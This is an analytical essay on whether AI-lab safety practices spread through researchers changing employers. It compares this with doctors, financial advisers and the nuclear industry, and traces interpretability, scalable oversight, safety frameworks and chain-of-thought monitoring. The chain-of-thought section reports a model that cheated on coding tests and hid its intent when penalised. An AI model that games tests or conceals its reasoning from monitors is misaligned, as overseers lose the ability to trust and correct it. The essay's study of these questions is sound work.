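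Molitor studied whether cardiologists ordered an early catheterization for heart attack patients or started with drugs and waited. In a catheterization, a thin tube threaded into the heart's arteries helps to show where the blockage is. On average, 48% of patients had the procedure within two days of reaching hospital, and the rate was ten percentage points higher in the region at the 75th percentile than in the region at the 25th. The data came from Medicare claims for 1998 to 2012 and covered 19,945 cardiologists and 669,397 heart attacks. Of these cardiologists, 3,089 moved from one of the country's 306 hospital regions to another.

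For each cardiologist who moved, Molitor subtracted the old region's catheterization rate from the new region's, leaving out the mover's own patients. He then compared cardiologists who had started in the same region and left for different ones. Before moving, those who went to high-rate regions had ordered the procedure about as often as those who went to low-rate regions, so cardiologists who used it often don't seem to have chosen regions where it was common. In the first year after the move, a cardiologist's own rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference between the regions. A cardiologist who moved from a region with a 40% rate to one with a 50% rate would order the procedure for six to eight more patients in every hundred. After the first year, the movers' rates came no closer to those of their new colleagues.

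Molitor concludes that the environment matters about twice as much as the doctor. The cardiologists' rates changed quickly and then did not keep drifting, which suggests that they were not gradually learning from new colleagues. People who moved late in their careers adapted about as much as people who moved early. Missing equipment is not the main explanation, because 89% of the patients were in hospitals with a catheterization laboratory and the results barely changed when Molitor looked only at those hospitals. The remaining explanations are money, the law, colleagues and how a hospital organises emergencies, and Molitor can't separate them with his data.

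Cardiologists who moved to hospitals with lower rates kept more of their old habits than those who moved to hospitals with higher rates. The same may not hold for testers who move from a thorough lab to a hasty one, because a tester usually lacks the authority to postpone a launch, whereas a cardiologist can order a catheterization herself.

There is better evidence about colleagues from family medicine. Young, Zepeda and colleagues (2023), in *Physician practice migration and changes in practice style*, tracked primary care doctors in Massachusetts over eight years as they moved to sites where they shared working space with new peers. The researchers looked at inappropriate referrals for MRI scans, meaning referrals that go against evidence-based standards. Doctors soon moved towards the average of their new group, whether or not that group followed the evidence. A difference of one percentage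 point between the old and new workplaces' rates of inappropriate referral went with a change of about 14% in a patient's probability of getting one. (This is a relative change in a probability, so it isn't comparable with Molitor's 0.6 to 0.8.)

A doctor with good habits who joined a group with bad ones tended to get worse, which should worry anyone who plans to improve a careless lab by joining it. But Young and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when the new colleagues differed more from one another. A lab whose teams disagree about what counts as a finished safety test may therefore change a newcomer's habits less than one where everybody works the same way.

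*Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) finds a larger role for the individual doctor. The study measured patients' total care rather than one procedure, using a 20% random sample of Medicare patients over 65 from 1998 to 2013. When doctors moved, the amount of care they gave each patient jumped towards the new region's average but closed only about 40% of the gap.

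The researchers also used moves by patients to separate the influence of doctors, patients and the "practice environment", which includes hospital capacity, ownership, and organisational culture and norms. Patients accounted for about half of the difference in care use between regions above and below the median, doctors for at least a third, and the practice environment for less than 15%. About two fifths of the doctors' share came from regional differences in the mix of specialists, not from doctors' habits. Differences in how doctors of the same specialty practise explained about 20% of the regional gap.

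The two results conflict less than they appear to, because when Badinski and colleagues analysed cardiology separately, they also found that the doctors explained little and the environment more. They suggest that cardiologists depend on physical facilities such as catheterization laboratories, though Molitor's check on hospitals that had such a laboratory counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A heart attack patient arrives in an emergency department that has its own procedures and staff, and the cardiologist on call joins a process already under way. A family doctor needs little equipment or help to order a blood test.

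Safety work at an AI lab includes both kinds of decision. Fully testing a new model for dangerous abilities resembles cardiology because it requires computing power, early access to the model and time in the launch schedule, so a newcomer will probably do it the lab's way. A researcher's old habits are more likely to survive in decisions closer to the family doctor's blood test, such as how to word the rules by which one model grades another, or whether to spend an afternoon on a strange result. Nearly all of the most consequential decisions, such as delaying a release, are of the first kind.

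### Newcomers who change their colleagues

The studies of doctors measured whether movers adapt to their colleagues, but not whether the colleagues also adapt to the movers. Molitor deliberately used regions large enough that one cardiologist would hardly affect the average. A newcomer could shift 70% of the way toward local practice and still pass on a new habit to the two or three people who work beside her.

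Financial advisers provide evidence that newcomers can change a firm's practices, although these advisers spread misconduct rather than safety. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont was notorious for fraud before it was expelled from the industry. Many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) tell this story in a draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* They add that FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined ones. The story alone proves little, because a firm willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may have been lax already.

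To get round this problem, the published version, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), used mergers. When two advisory firms merge, they combine their offices in the cities where both have one. An adviser in one city may then share an office with people who have misconduct records, while a colleague from the same firm in another city gets new officemates with clean records. The study compared such advisers, who had not chosen their new officemates, within the same firm. This removed the effect of anything common to the whole firm, including its reasons for merging. The study counted only the new officemates' misconduct from before the merger, which the adviser could not have influenced.

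An adviser whose new officemates had a history of misconduct was 37% more likely to commit misconduct afterwards. The absolute change is small because misconduct is rare. The 2015 draft covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and puts the increase at 38%. In that draft, 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger, and a 37% increase would raise that share to about 2.5%.

Dimmock and colleagues tested several other explanations in the draft. They randomly assigned advisers to offices within their merged firm 5,000 times and never got an effect as large as the real one. The result barely changed when they left out everyone qualified as a sales supervisor, so lax bosses were not the cause. It also held for advisers at the acquiring firm, whose rules and supervision presumably stayed in force. This is the clearest evidence against a strong version of the employer view,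 because these advisers picked up behaviour from newcomers while their employer stayed the same. The draft also found weaker evidence that the larger of two merging offices influenced the smaller one more than the smaller influenced the larger.

*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) estimates that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases through colleagues' influence. It adds that people seem to learn bad behaviour from colleagues more easily than good, but gives no figure for how often honest colleagues reform a dishonest one. Young and colleagues found that doctors shifted in both directions. The difference may come from the rewards, since an adviser who learns to trade a client's shares needlessly earns commissions, whereas a family doctor has much less to gain from an extra scan. An AI lab racing to launch saves time when it cuts a test short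 and loses time when it adds one, so a recruit from a careless lab might spread her habits more easily than a recruit from a careful one.

Good methods can also spread through a newcomer. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine had small groups of students make paper sailboats on a production line. A member of one group then moved to another, bringing a routine that was either better or worse than the second group's own. The researchers led some groups to see the newcomer as part of the same larger team, while other groups saw the newcomer as an outsider. Groups that saw the newcomer as a teammate tended to adopt the routine when it was better and reject it when it was worse. Groups that saw the newcomer as an outsider seldom adopted the routine, even when it was better.

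A recruit from a rival lab starts as an outsider, and the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic gives staff on each side reasons to distrust the other's ways of working. The quality of a safety routine is also much harder to see than the quality of a paper-folding method, which the students could judge by counting finished boats after a few minutes. A better test for dangerous behaviour finds more problems, so for the first few months it may seem to cause bad news and delay.

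### Culture under turnover

In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2021) combine the workplace's influence and the newcomers' influence in one mathematical model, which covers hiring, socialisation and turnover. Each member has a score for how fully they share the culture that managers want. The organisation hires to replace people who leave and to grow, and it can be more or less selective about whether recruits already fit. After recruits arrive, managers and colleagues raise their scores, while fading commitment lowers them. Members with low scores are more likely to leave.

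The two researchers ran computer simulations of the model for different kinds of organisation. They found that entry, exit and growth play a central role in culture, so anyone who studies only how organisations train their recruits will miss much of what happens. In simulations they first published in 1991, culture tended to settle at a stable level even when many people came and went. Departures can reinforce a culture because the people who fit it worst leave first. At a lab whose managers care most about speed, the people who fit worst are the worried researchers in Hirschman's argument.

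A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows when newcomers can shift the average. Give every employee a score from 0 to 1 for how much care they take over safety. Let *T* be the level that the leaders reward, *h* the average score of new recruits, and *n* the share of staff who arrived in the past year. Each year everyone moves a fraction *q* of the way from their own score towards *T*, and the people who leave are no different from the rest. If *n* stays the same for years, the average settles at

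(*qT* + (1 − *q*)*nh*) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*n*).

This is an average of the level the leaders reward, weighted by *q*, and the level recruits bring, weighted by (1 − *q*)*n*. Suppose the leaders of a careless lab reward a level of 0.4 and every recruit arrives at 0.8.

| How far staff move towards the leaders' level each year | 10% of staff are new | 50% of staff are new |
|---|---|---|
| Half the way (*q* = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
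| A fifth of the way (*q* = 0.2) | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The top left cell could describe a settled company with strong management, where hiring people twice as careful as the leaders want makes almost no difference. In the bottom right cell, the lab doubles its staff every year and gives new staff little training, and their habits have twice as much influence as the leaders' wishes.

But the table's figures hold only if every recruit is careful, and few of a lab's recruits work on safety. If 3% of recruits, in line with Glass.ai's count of safety staff, arrive at 0.8 and the others at 0.4, the recruits' average is only 0.412, and the figure in the bottom right cell falls from 0.67 to 0.41. One safety researcher among hundreds of employees hardly affects this average. To have more effect, she has to change what the leaders reward or how firmly the lab trains everyone else.

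### The nuclear navy and the civilian power industry

The US nuclear navy is the closest thing to an example of staff carrying a safety culture from one kind of organisation to another. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme for three decades, interviewed prospective officers himself and demanded strict adherence to procedure, constant training and personal responsibility for mistakes. Many of the navy's officers and reactor operators later took jobs at civilian power plants.

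Veterans of the nuclear navy could not make the civilian nuclear industry safe just by working there. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004) recounts that the four men on duty in the control room when the accident began had all been in the nuclear navy. Their training, in the navy and afterwards, had taught them never to let the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system fill up with water. When their instruments suggested that it was filling, they followed this rule and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse because coolant was escaping through a valve that had stuck open.

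The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the operators' actions but put much of the blame on their training, the plant's management, the equipment and the federal regulator. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. Engineers at the company that built both reactors understood the danger, but nobody had clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island. The industry had skilled people and the relevant knowledge, but no reliable way to pass lessons between plants.

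The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the Nautilus, the navy's first nuclear submarine. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how Wilkinson and other navy veterans in senior posts at INPO adapted Rickover's principles into standards for the civilian industry. Navy veterans who worked at the plants, by contrast, had followed their employers' rules.

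INPO could also check whether plants followed them. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other companies, spend about two weeks watching people work at a plant, then grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but has presented them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run company had to sit among his peers while they saw his result. The industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums. INPO also collects incident reports, sends the lessons to every plant, and reviews training programmes for accreditation.

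INPO was full of experts and had the right to inspect plants, but it made little progress at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the executives' own jobs were at risk. It criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, another navy veteran, then bypassed the managers and sent the company a blunt letter, and its two most senior executives soon left. Rees treats this as a turning point in INPO's willingness to use its influence.

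The industry's record improved greatly. By its own figures, emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and the companies gained years of experience with their reactors. INPO also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught in time.

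Power companies also had unusually good reasons to accept this pressure. An accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them, and most companies had no competitor in the regions where they sold electricity, so they lost little by helping one another. The regulator could also close a plant that ignored INPO's advice. AI labs share the worry about public reaction to some extent, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and a lab that explains how it made its model safer may also reveal how it made the model capable.

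### Rank, group moves and fast growth at AI labs

Nearly everyone in the studies of doctors and advisers was an ordinary practitioner, so the findings apply better to a researcher who joins an existing team than to someone who takes it over. Wilkinson had far more influence on reactor safety than the navy veterans in the control room at Three Mile Island, and their difference in rank matters at least as much as anything they had learned in the navy. Leike joined Anthropic to lead a team, while Vallone joined as a member of it. Scandinaro holds a senior post as OpenAI's head of preparedness, but he depends on other executives for the time and computing power his tests need. For any senior hire, it matters whether she can stop a launch herself or only recommend stopping it.

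The number of people who move together also matters. Molitor analysed cardiologists as individuals joining established regions, and most of the difference disappeared within a year. The mergers in the study of advisers brought in groups, and in the median merger, 20 advisers from the acquired firm and 32 from the acquiring one ended up sharing offices. People who arrive together can keep reminding each other how they used to work and support each other in arguments. But Kane's experiment suggests that a group that keeps to itself may continue to be seen as outsiders. Anthropic's founders avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI together and becoming the employer, so the people who had to fit in were those they hired later.

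Fast growth makes any lab easier to change, for better or worse. At the rate Anthropic was hiring in 2025, existing staff may struggle to teach new hires. Hospitals and power stations have had decades to settle their procedures, while AI labs have to rethink many of their tests whenever models gain a new ability. A safety researcher who arrives while a lab is still deciding how to test its AI agents can help write the procedure. So can an engineer from a lab that hardly tests its agents, and labs hire many more engineers than safety researchers.

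## How four safety practices spread between AI labs

Comparing the public history of a safety practice with the dates when researchers changed employers rules out several plausible stories about who brought what to whom. A recruit cannot have introduced something that her new lab was already doing, or brought a method that her old lab invented after she left. For each of the four practices, the dates also help to show whether rivals could have read about it, and whether an outside evaluator or a government was pressing them to adopt it.

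### Interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to find out what happens inside a model, and its early history follows Chris Olah's career. According to his website, he worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI and then cofounded Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes him as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding all the parts of a neural network. Until 2020 the field mostly studied models that recognise images. For example, researchers found a neuron that detected cars based on whether wheel detectors were active below it.

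When Olah and Amodei left OpenAI, they decided to apply the same approach to language models, and Anthropic made it central to the company's direction. By 2021 the new lab had worked out some of the mathematics and built the software. Much of the earlier work was public, so other companies could have done this too. But Anthropic had Olah's judgement about what to try next, and as a founder he could get the staff and computers to try it.

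OpenAI continued interpretability research after Olah left. In May 2023, its researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of what the neurons in GPT-2 respond to. Anthropic later used AI systems in much the same way to label what it found inside its own models. The method reached Anthropic through OpenAI's publication, which came out more than two years after Olah changed jobs.

DeepMind already had a language model interpretability team when Neel Nanda joined it, so he did not introduce the practice there. He had previously worked on interpretability at Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that Olah's work on image models had drawn him into the field. Olah then hired him, and he was about the fourth person on Anthropic's interpretability team. When he recorded an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he had left Anthropic to work independently and was about to join DeepMind.

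He told 80,000 Hours in another interview that he had joined the team as an individual researcher and ended up running it "by accident" after its lead stepped down a few months later. Nobody had planned this as a way to transfer Anthropic's methods, though it could easily look that way in hindsight. Without the vacancy, he might have had much less influence on what DeepMind studied.

The team's technical choices are well documented, and many of them concern sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, because the model has more concepts to represent than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to express the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or feature, stands for one concept that a person can recognise. Anthropic found more than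 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei says Anthropic discovered the technique's usefulness "in parallel with others".

An April 2024 progress report by Google DeepMind's team shows how the details reached a rival. The team said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the report, and it had tested several of Anthropic's suggestions. One, from January, was "ghost grads", a change to the training meant to revive dictionary entries that never became active. The team found that it worked less well than their existing method of resetting those entries. They then improved ghost grads enough to be competitive but saw no strong reason to switch.

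They also tried a list of improvements from Anthropic's February update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes this research, but adopted only one, a setting. By then Anthropic had added a note to its page saying that its views on that setting had changed in March. Nanda could not have brought these suggestions with him, because he had left Anthropic at least a year before it published them. He may still have made his colleagues more inclined to read Anthropic's updates and take them seriously.

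Within a year the two labs disagreed about the value of the whole technique. DeepMind's team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful better than simpler tools. It chose the task of detecting harmful requests that users had disguised with jailbreaks, and tested each detector on jailbreaks it had not seen before. The simpler tool was a linear probe. If a model's internal numbers for a prompt are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, a probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

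score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A probe raises an alarm when its score is above a chosen threshold. The probes did better than detectors built from autoencoder features. The DeepMind team had learned a great deal from Anthropic but did not adopt its conclusions, and in March 2025 it decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Marks, of Anthropic, replied that the test was a poor way to judge autoencoders, because even a perfect dictionary of concepts might not make a detector generalise better. He thought the harder problem was choosing tasks where interpretability had a realistic chance of helping.

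DeepMind's work on probes then changed a product, Google's Gemini models. According to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, Arthur Conmy was one of the core engineers who first added probes to the deployed models. Probes are much older than this branch of interpretability, and Anthropic had also published evidence that they work on frontier models. Conmy's website says he worked at Redwood Research and then did independent research before joining Google DeepMind in 2023, so he had not come from a rival lab.

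Nanda describes the work behind such a change, which explains why a published method may go unused. The people who run a frontier model want to know whether a safety technique solves a problem they care about, what else it does to the model, what it costs to run and how much code they must change. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. That might count as a success in a paper, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would get a million false alarms. Nanda's other example is strengthening a "be ethical" concept inside Gemini. The arithmetic would be simple, but engineers would have to alter highly optimised code that many other teams depend on.

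Conmy reportedly joined Anthropic in June 2026. If he did, Anthropic would gain more from this experience than from another paper about probes. His sense of which objections to expect would help more than his knowledge of Google's software, though it is too early to know what came of the move. Josh Engels, one of his co-authors on the work that prepared probes for Gemini, went to METR two months later.

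Labs also get these methods from people who haven't come from another lab. Nanda has mentored about 50 people, and seven of them were working at frontier AI companies when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. Conmy had trained through MATS. These newcomers to the industry bring a shared way of working to the labs that hire them, and nobody reports their hiring as a move between rivals.

Labs faced little outside pressure to adopt interpretability. Amodei argued that governments should not yet require labs to examine their models this way, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what to do. He preferred requiring labs to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability before release. He also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn its lead in interpretability into a commercial advantage, which gave them a reason to invest in it that was unrelated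 to hiring Anthropic's staff.

### Scalable oversight and automated alignment research

The problem that scalable oversight addresses was public before Anthropic existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described the difficulty of supervising a system when checking its work properly is too expensive to do often. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Schulman. As they later changed jobs, people who already knew the problem spread across the labs.

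In 2018, while at DeepMind, Jan Leike was the lead author of a proposal called recursive reward modelling. People would train a model to help them judge a task, use its help to train a more capable model, and then use that model to help judge harder tasks. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. When OpenAI published its approach to alignment in August 2022, with Leike as an author, it named recursive reward modelling as its main direction for helping people evaluate AI systems.

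The 2018 paper's proposal became a priority at OpenAI after its lead author came to run the alignment team. OpenAI could have read the paper without hiring him, but labs have many published proposals to choose from. The same document also set the goal of training AI systems to do alignment research. In July 2023 the superalignment team made that goal more specific by proposing to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

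The weak-to-strong experiment was part of this programme, and it came with a measure that other researchers could reuse. The measure compares how well the strong model does under weak supervision with how well it does when it learns from correct answers. The share of the gap that the strong model closes is

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

For example, a weak supervisor might score 60%, and the strong model might score 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 84% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 0.8 of the gap. A result of 0 means the strong model only matches its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes didn't lower the strong model's score.

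The paper had 12 authors. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu later worked at Anthropic. Another author, Bowen Baker, stayed at OpenAI and worked on monitoring models' reasoning. Both labs therefore had people who had done the experiment.

In 2026, Anthropic returned to the problem by asking several copies of Claude to propose ways of improving weak-to-strong training, run experiments and share what they found. The copies recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for human researchers who spent a week working with existing methods. The work used the same problem and measure as OpenAI's 2023 paper, and Kirchner and Leike were authors on both. It also shared the wider aim of automating alignment research, which OpenAI had announced in 2023.

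This is the best evidence among the four practices that a research programme moved with its staff, but it is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had released code for the experiment with its 2023 paper and offered outsiders $10 million in grants to work on similar problems. Anthropic had also been studying scalable oversight since 2022. The task suits automation because a computer can score each attempt, and any competent lab could have given it to its models. The recruits better explain why Anthropic chose this problem than how it knew what to do.

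The result also came from small models, and the best new method did not produce a clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. As with DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, success in research did not lead directly to a change in how the lab built its products.

Work on debate, another safety method, continued at DeepMind after the researcher who brought it there had left. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person who could not solve the problem alone decides which is right. Irving joined DeepMind the following year. In July 2024, after he had left for Britain's AI Security Institute, DeepMind researchers published a large set of experiments in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones. Debate did better than having a single AI adviser argue for an answer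 that might be wrong, but its advantage over judges answering without help depended on the task.

Irving's arrival probably made DeepMind more likely to study debate, because he had invented the method with two colleagues and knew its problems well. By 2024 the lab could continue the work without him. A newcomer's interest may become a team's interest within a few years, if the newcomer has time to hire and teach other people.

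As models began to write more code than people could read, the labs had a practical reason to study scalable oversight, even though no government required it.

### Dangerous-capability tests and frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks spread differently. They consist of if-then commitments that take effect if tests show, for example, that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or can copy itself to another computer and keep running.

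Outside evaluators were involved from the beginning. In early 2023 Beth Barnes's evaluations project, which later became METR, tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to acquire resources and copy themselves. Barnes had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, according to a comment on *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, so her team could draw on experience from two labs. In May 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations published a joint paper arguing that labs should test for extreme risks and base decisions about training and release on the results.

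Anthropic published the first full framework, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023 and thanked the evaluators for their help. The evaluators published their own general description of such policies the same month. Before its AI safety summit that November, the British government asked leading companies to explain their safety policies publicly. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

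Given these dates, staff moves between labs can explain little of this spread. OpenAI's framework came more than two years before Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic to run its preparedness work. No known hire from Anthropic would account for either OpenAI's framework or Google DeepMind's. Both companies could read Anthropic's policy, were in contact with the same evaluators, and were dealing with governments that wanted something similar.

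At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included Meta and xAI, which few safety researchers wanted to join. Both published a framework that February, and the deadline explains this timing much better than hiring does. Frameworks are also the only one of the four practices that clearly spread to companies near the bottom on safety.

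Laws later made parts of the practice compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union also has rules for the most capable general models, and a code of practice explains how companies can comply. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The EU rules still apply to companies that don't sign, whereas a recruit can only recommend a policy to a new employer.

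Publishing a framework changed what some labs did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent. Neither lab had to show that its model was definitely dangerous before acting.

xAI's written commitment had less visible effect. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a public report on its safety tests and published one only the following month, so outsiders could not tell at launch which dangerous abilities it had tested for. Critics could compare the company's behaviour with its framework, but the framework didn't make xAI report on time.

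The commitments also became weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it removed this promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

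The new version relies more on public plans for improving safeguards, which Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, defended the change. The argument for it is that one careful lab gains little by stopping if less careful labs carry on, and may lose the influence it could use to improve their behaviour. A detailed report could also be more useful than a promise so rigid that a company will reinterpret it when it has to keep it.

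The argument against the change is that the promise mattered most in the situation that Anthropic now exempts. A lab in a close race is more tempted to release a model early than one with a comfortable lead, so it has a greater need for a rule that it can't easily set aside. *Racing to the Precipice* also predicts that the leader will take fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and Anthropic's new policy explicitly allows something close to this.

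The rewrite also shows that having many safety researchers does not guarantee that a lab will keep high standards. Anthropic probably had the largest safety staff of any lab, and it still dropped its clearest commitment to stop. Its safety researchers may have agreed with the decision, so this does not prove that they lacked influence. Anthropic also did not need anyone to bring the idea of a competitive exemption from OpenAI, since both labs faced the same pressure from rivals.

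### Keeping chains of thought readable

The newest of the four practices is checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to misbehave. This depends on today's models reasoning in text that people can read. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which solved hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, in late 2024. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* quotes Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, who called this readability a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto".

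A lab's own training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test pass without writing the program the test was meant to check. The model often wrote down its intention to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for these thoughts, it stopped mentioning the plan but continued to cheat. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave a similar reason for not applying such pressure.

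In July 2025 this advice gained support across the industry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as METR, Redwood Research and other outside organisations. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, co-wrote the paper. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were then at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. All three later joined OpenAI.

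They cannot have brought the practice to OpenAI, because the company had already explained it and its research leaders had signed the joint paper. They also came from outside evaluators rather than a rival lab. The move gave them access to the people who would decide whether OpenAI kept the practice when it became burdensome.

That decision became more pressing in the summer of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reports that some AI company employees were discussing new kinds of models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal that companies avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. An outsider emailing the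 same people would have been less likely to get a conversation and would have known less about the designs they were considering.

It is unclear whether this changed the models. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang later that month. Its research leaders then said they agreed with the three that keeping frontier models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

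An agreement would be easier to check if labs could measure what they had promised to protect. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers proposed measuring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning includes everything a person would need to reach the same answer. If a model writes "try the second method" and then gives a correct solution, its reasoning might be legible but would have poor coverage. The researchers published a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade both, so a rival lab could start using the measures without hiring anyone.

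The grades could miss a motive that had no effect on the answer, because a chain of thought could leave it out and still be clear and complete enough to explain the answer. They are better suited to detecting a decline from one model to the next, especially if a lab changes its training or lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, without producing text.

Even a lab that accepts the norm can break it by mistake. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward system access to the written reasoning of several Claude models during part of their training. The models could have learned to write reasoning that earned better scores. Anthropic's researchers had co-signed the joint paper the year before, but following the norm also required checking the training software. A recruit who had dealt with this kind of error elsewhere might have helped more than one who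 supported the norm.

### Moves compared with publication and outside pressure

The four histories look quite different when they are set side by side.

| | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Frontier safety frameworks | Readable chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it began | Google and OpenAI, on image models | Google, OpenAI and universities in 2016 | Anthropic and outside evaluators in 2023 | OpenAI in 2024 |
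| Later adoption | Anthropic by 2021; DeepMind before Nanda came | OpenAI and Anthropic by 2022 | OpenAI in 2023; Google DeepMind in 2024; Meta and xAI in 2025 | Researchers at four companies backed it in 2025 |
| People who could have brought it | Olah, and Nanda in part | Leike and Irving | No known recruit from a rival lab | No known recruit from a rival lab |
| Public before the move? | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
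| Outside pressure | Little | Little | Evaluators, governments and later laws | Outside researchers, but no specific law |
| Effect on conduct | Probes in Gemini | Mostly on research | Stricter safeguards at some launches | Disputed |

Staff moves probably mattered most in the cases of Olah and Leike. Both had already published the ideas they took with them, so their new employers could have learned the basics without hiring them. But each gained the authority to commit a lab to one idea for years when it could have chosen others. Veterans of the nuclear navy also had the most influence where they set the standards.

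Publication is usually enough to explain how ordinary methods spread. Because Anthropic published its suggestions for sparse autoencoders, people at DeepMind who had no stake in them could test them. They did so within about three months of reading them and rejected most of them on the evidence. A recruit from Anthropic might have saved DeepMind some of this work, but might also have persuaded it to adopt a method out of loyalty to old colleagues.

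Publishing safety research can spread capabilities, as staff moves can, but a paper can reach every lab at once, not just the one that hires a recruit. Nanda told AXRP about research at Anthropic on "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it to repeat patterns from earlier in a text. He suspected that the published work had helped to inspire a new model design intended to compete with existing ones. He did not know whether the design would matter, but he worried that it might.

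Publication and staff moves also affect each other, so they shouldn't be counted as separate channels. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Willison (2025) reports that he left partly because he was frustrated by the obstacles to publishing his research there. If a lab keeps its safety work secret, rivals have more to gain from hiring its researchers, and the researchers have another reason to leave.

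Outside pressure did the most to spread the frameworks, including to labs that staff changing jobs tended to avoid. It was less effective at making those labs follow the frameworks carefully. A government can require a company to publish a test procedure and punish the company for ignoring it, but can't easily tell whether the people running the test would recognise a worrying result. Experienced staff should matter most in recognising such results, but there is the least public information about this part of their work.

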